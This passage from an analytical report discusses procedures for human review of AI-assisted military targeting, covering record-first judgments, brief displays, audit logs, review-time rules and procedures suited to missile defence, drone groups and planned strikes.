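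Recording a judgment before seeing advice does not always stop people from accepting wrong advice. In the aircraft-identification experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, participants answered before they received advice, yet some cadets and members of the public still switched to a wrong recommendation. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first helped.

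An officer in a hurry can also defeat the procedure by typing a guess just to reveal the answer. Others may defend their first judgment out of pride and reject good advice. The procedure fits badly when the software found the target, because the officer can infer from receiving the file that the software detected something. Mixing in files on ordinary buildings and vehicles that the software did not select would hide that clue, but it would give officers more to read.

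The Cove proposes an exchange at the targeting board that works in the opposite direction. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each one before deciding. This ensures the commander has heard where the recommendation came from, but it also means the commander hears a score like 0.94 before forming an independent judgment. Reading out the origin of the data first and the score last would keep most of the benefit.

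### Brief displays with detail on demand

A good display shortens the officer's check of a proposed target. The first screen might show the target, the date of the newest image, the nearest civilian building and the fact most likely to change the decision. The officer could open the images and reports behind each item if something looked odd.

In the review-time model, this lowers T, which both saves time and catches more errors, as few remedies do. If T falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 while delay still costs 1 per minute, the best review time falls from 15 minutes to about 9, and the share of errors missed falls from 5 per cent to 2.5. Checking also remains worthwhile until delay costs 40 per minute, twice the earlier limit.

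Whether real displays achieve this depends on what they contain. In Mercado's experiment with unmanned vehicles, short displays of reasons and uncertainty improved decisions without slowing people down. Image-recognition software instead puts labels such as "vehicle" or "person" on a video feed, which are quick to read but give an officer nothing to check. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that people assume these labels will reduce error and improve ethical decisions, but that no evidence yet shows that they do.

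Somebody must also choose what the first screen leaves out, and a busy officer may never open the second screen. A clear entry that listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard facility would only have helped people make the mistake faster. Showing the record's age might have helped, but people in Wright's convoy experiment did not know how to use a report's age. A stricter design would lock the approval button until the officer had opened a recent image.

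Designers could use exercises to find out what belongs on the first screen. The last question in The Cove's script for legal officers is what they would ask if they had ten more seconds. If most officers in an exercise would ask the same thing, the first screen should show the answer.

### Logs for later audit

An army can use logs to change what it lets the software do soon afterwards, though they come too late to protect the targets they record. Wei and Shu would log the model and version used, the prompts, the applicable rules, what people did and the outcome. They would also let the armed forces freeze a version and return to an earlier one, so that the forces can act if an audit finds that a new version is worse. The Cove would also record the checks that people made and any flags on the data, and would combine records from many units to find patterns.

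An audit must be large enough to find rare mistakes. If 2 per cent of strikes are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing none, while a sample of 150 has a 5 per cent chance. Auditors also have to review rejected targets to learn whether the software or the officers were too cautious.

Logs fail when the wrong people hold the information. Wei and Shu warn that if users have only the supplier's documents to tell them how a model behaves, they may be unable to reconstruct why it suppressed or refused an output. A more common reason logs fail is probably that nobody acts on them. Officials said an analyst's note about the Minab site never reached the targeting database. An audit system needs someone with the power to correct the database or withdraw the software, and a deadline for that person to respond.

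### Using saved time for checks

If the commander keeps the original strike time, staff can use the time that software saves for checking. They might get a new satellite image, call someone who knows the area, or let a tired officer sleep.

Commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and they have strong reasons to do so. The clearest example so far comes from Iran. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military intervention, reports that Central Command credited AI-assisted systems for the tempo of more than 1,000 targets in one day there.

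Good intentions probably won't reverse this under pressure, so the protection has to be a rule. A headquarters could set a minimum review for each class of target and add targets to the day's list only while it has enough reviewers. The rule would be easy to audit but unpopular, because the monthly reports to senior leaders measure speed, and a list that stops at 200 of 1,000 targets would look like a failure even if the rest could wait.

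### Matching remedies to operations

No single set of these measures suits every attack. The Cove recommends that the Australian armed forces publish a grid that sets the procedure for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and AI role. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, the grid would have 45 cells. The Cove leaves them for the armed forces to fill in, but three operations show how much the entries would have to differ.

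In missile defence, the crew relies on limits that the captain set beforehand and keeps a veto that it may have time to use once. Nobody can record an independent judgment in 11 seconds, and the display should show little more than the track and any friendly aircraft nearby. The limits must fit the local threat. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado used missile criteria that were too broad. A crew could let the system fire automatically only at tracks that closely match a missile the enemy actually has, and require approval for other tracks when there is time. The crew should also turn off automatic mode when the threat passes, because most alarms will then be false.

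Drone groups are harder to control because the targets move and there are too many decisions for slow approval. They need tight limits: a small area, a short flight, a cap on attacks and, if the ICRC is right, only targets that are military by nature. Letting an operator veto attacks instead of approving each one is defensible in a stretch of front that civilians have left. Each attack near homes or on a road in use should need approval, and a drone that loses its link there should not attack. An operator who needs 14 seconds to check each proposed attack can check about four a minute, and the commander should launch no more drones than that rate allows.

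A veto is unsuitable for planned strikes, because nothing is gained by letting an attack go ahead merely because no one has objected. The staff have time to record their own judgment first, consult a source the software did not use, ask for a second signature on grave cases and keep a full log. They should also split the review into a long check, which can take place days ahead, and a short one just before launch, which can look only for changes. In the earlier example of a target whose use might change, a second check one hour before the strike cuts the risk from 22 per cent to 2 per cent, provided the officer who makes it can still call off the attack.
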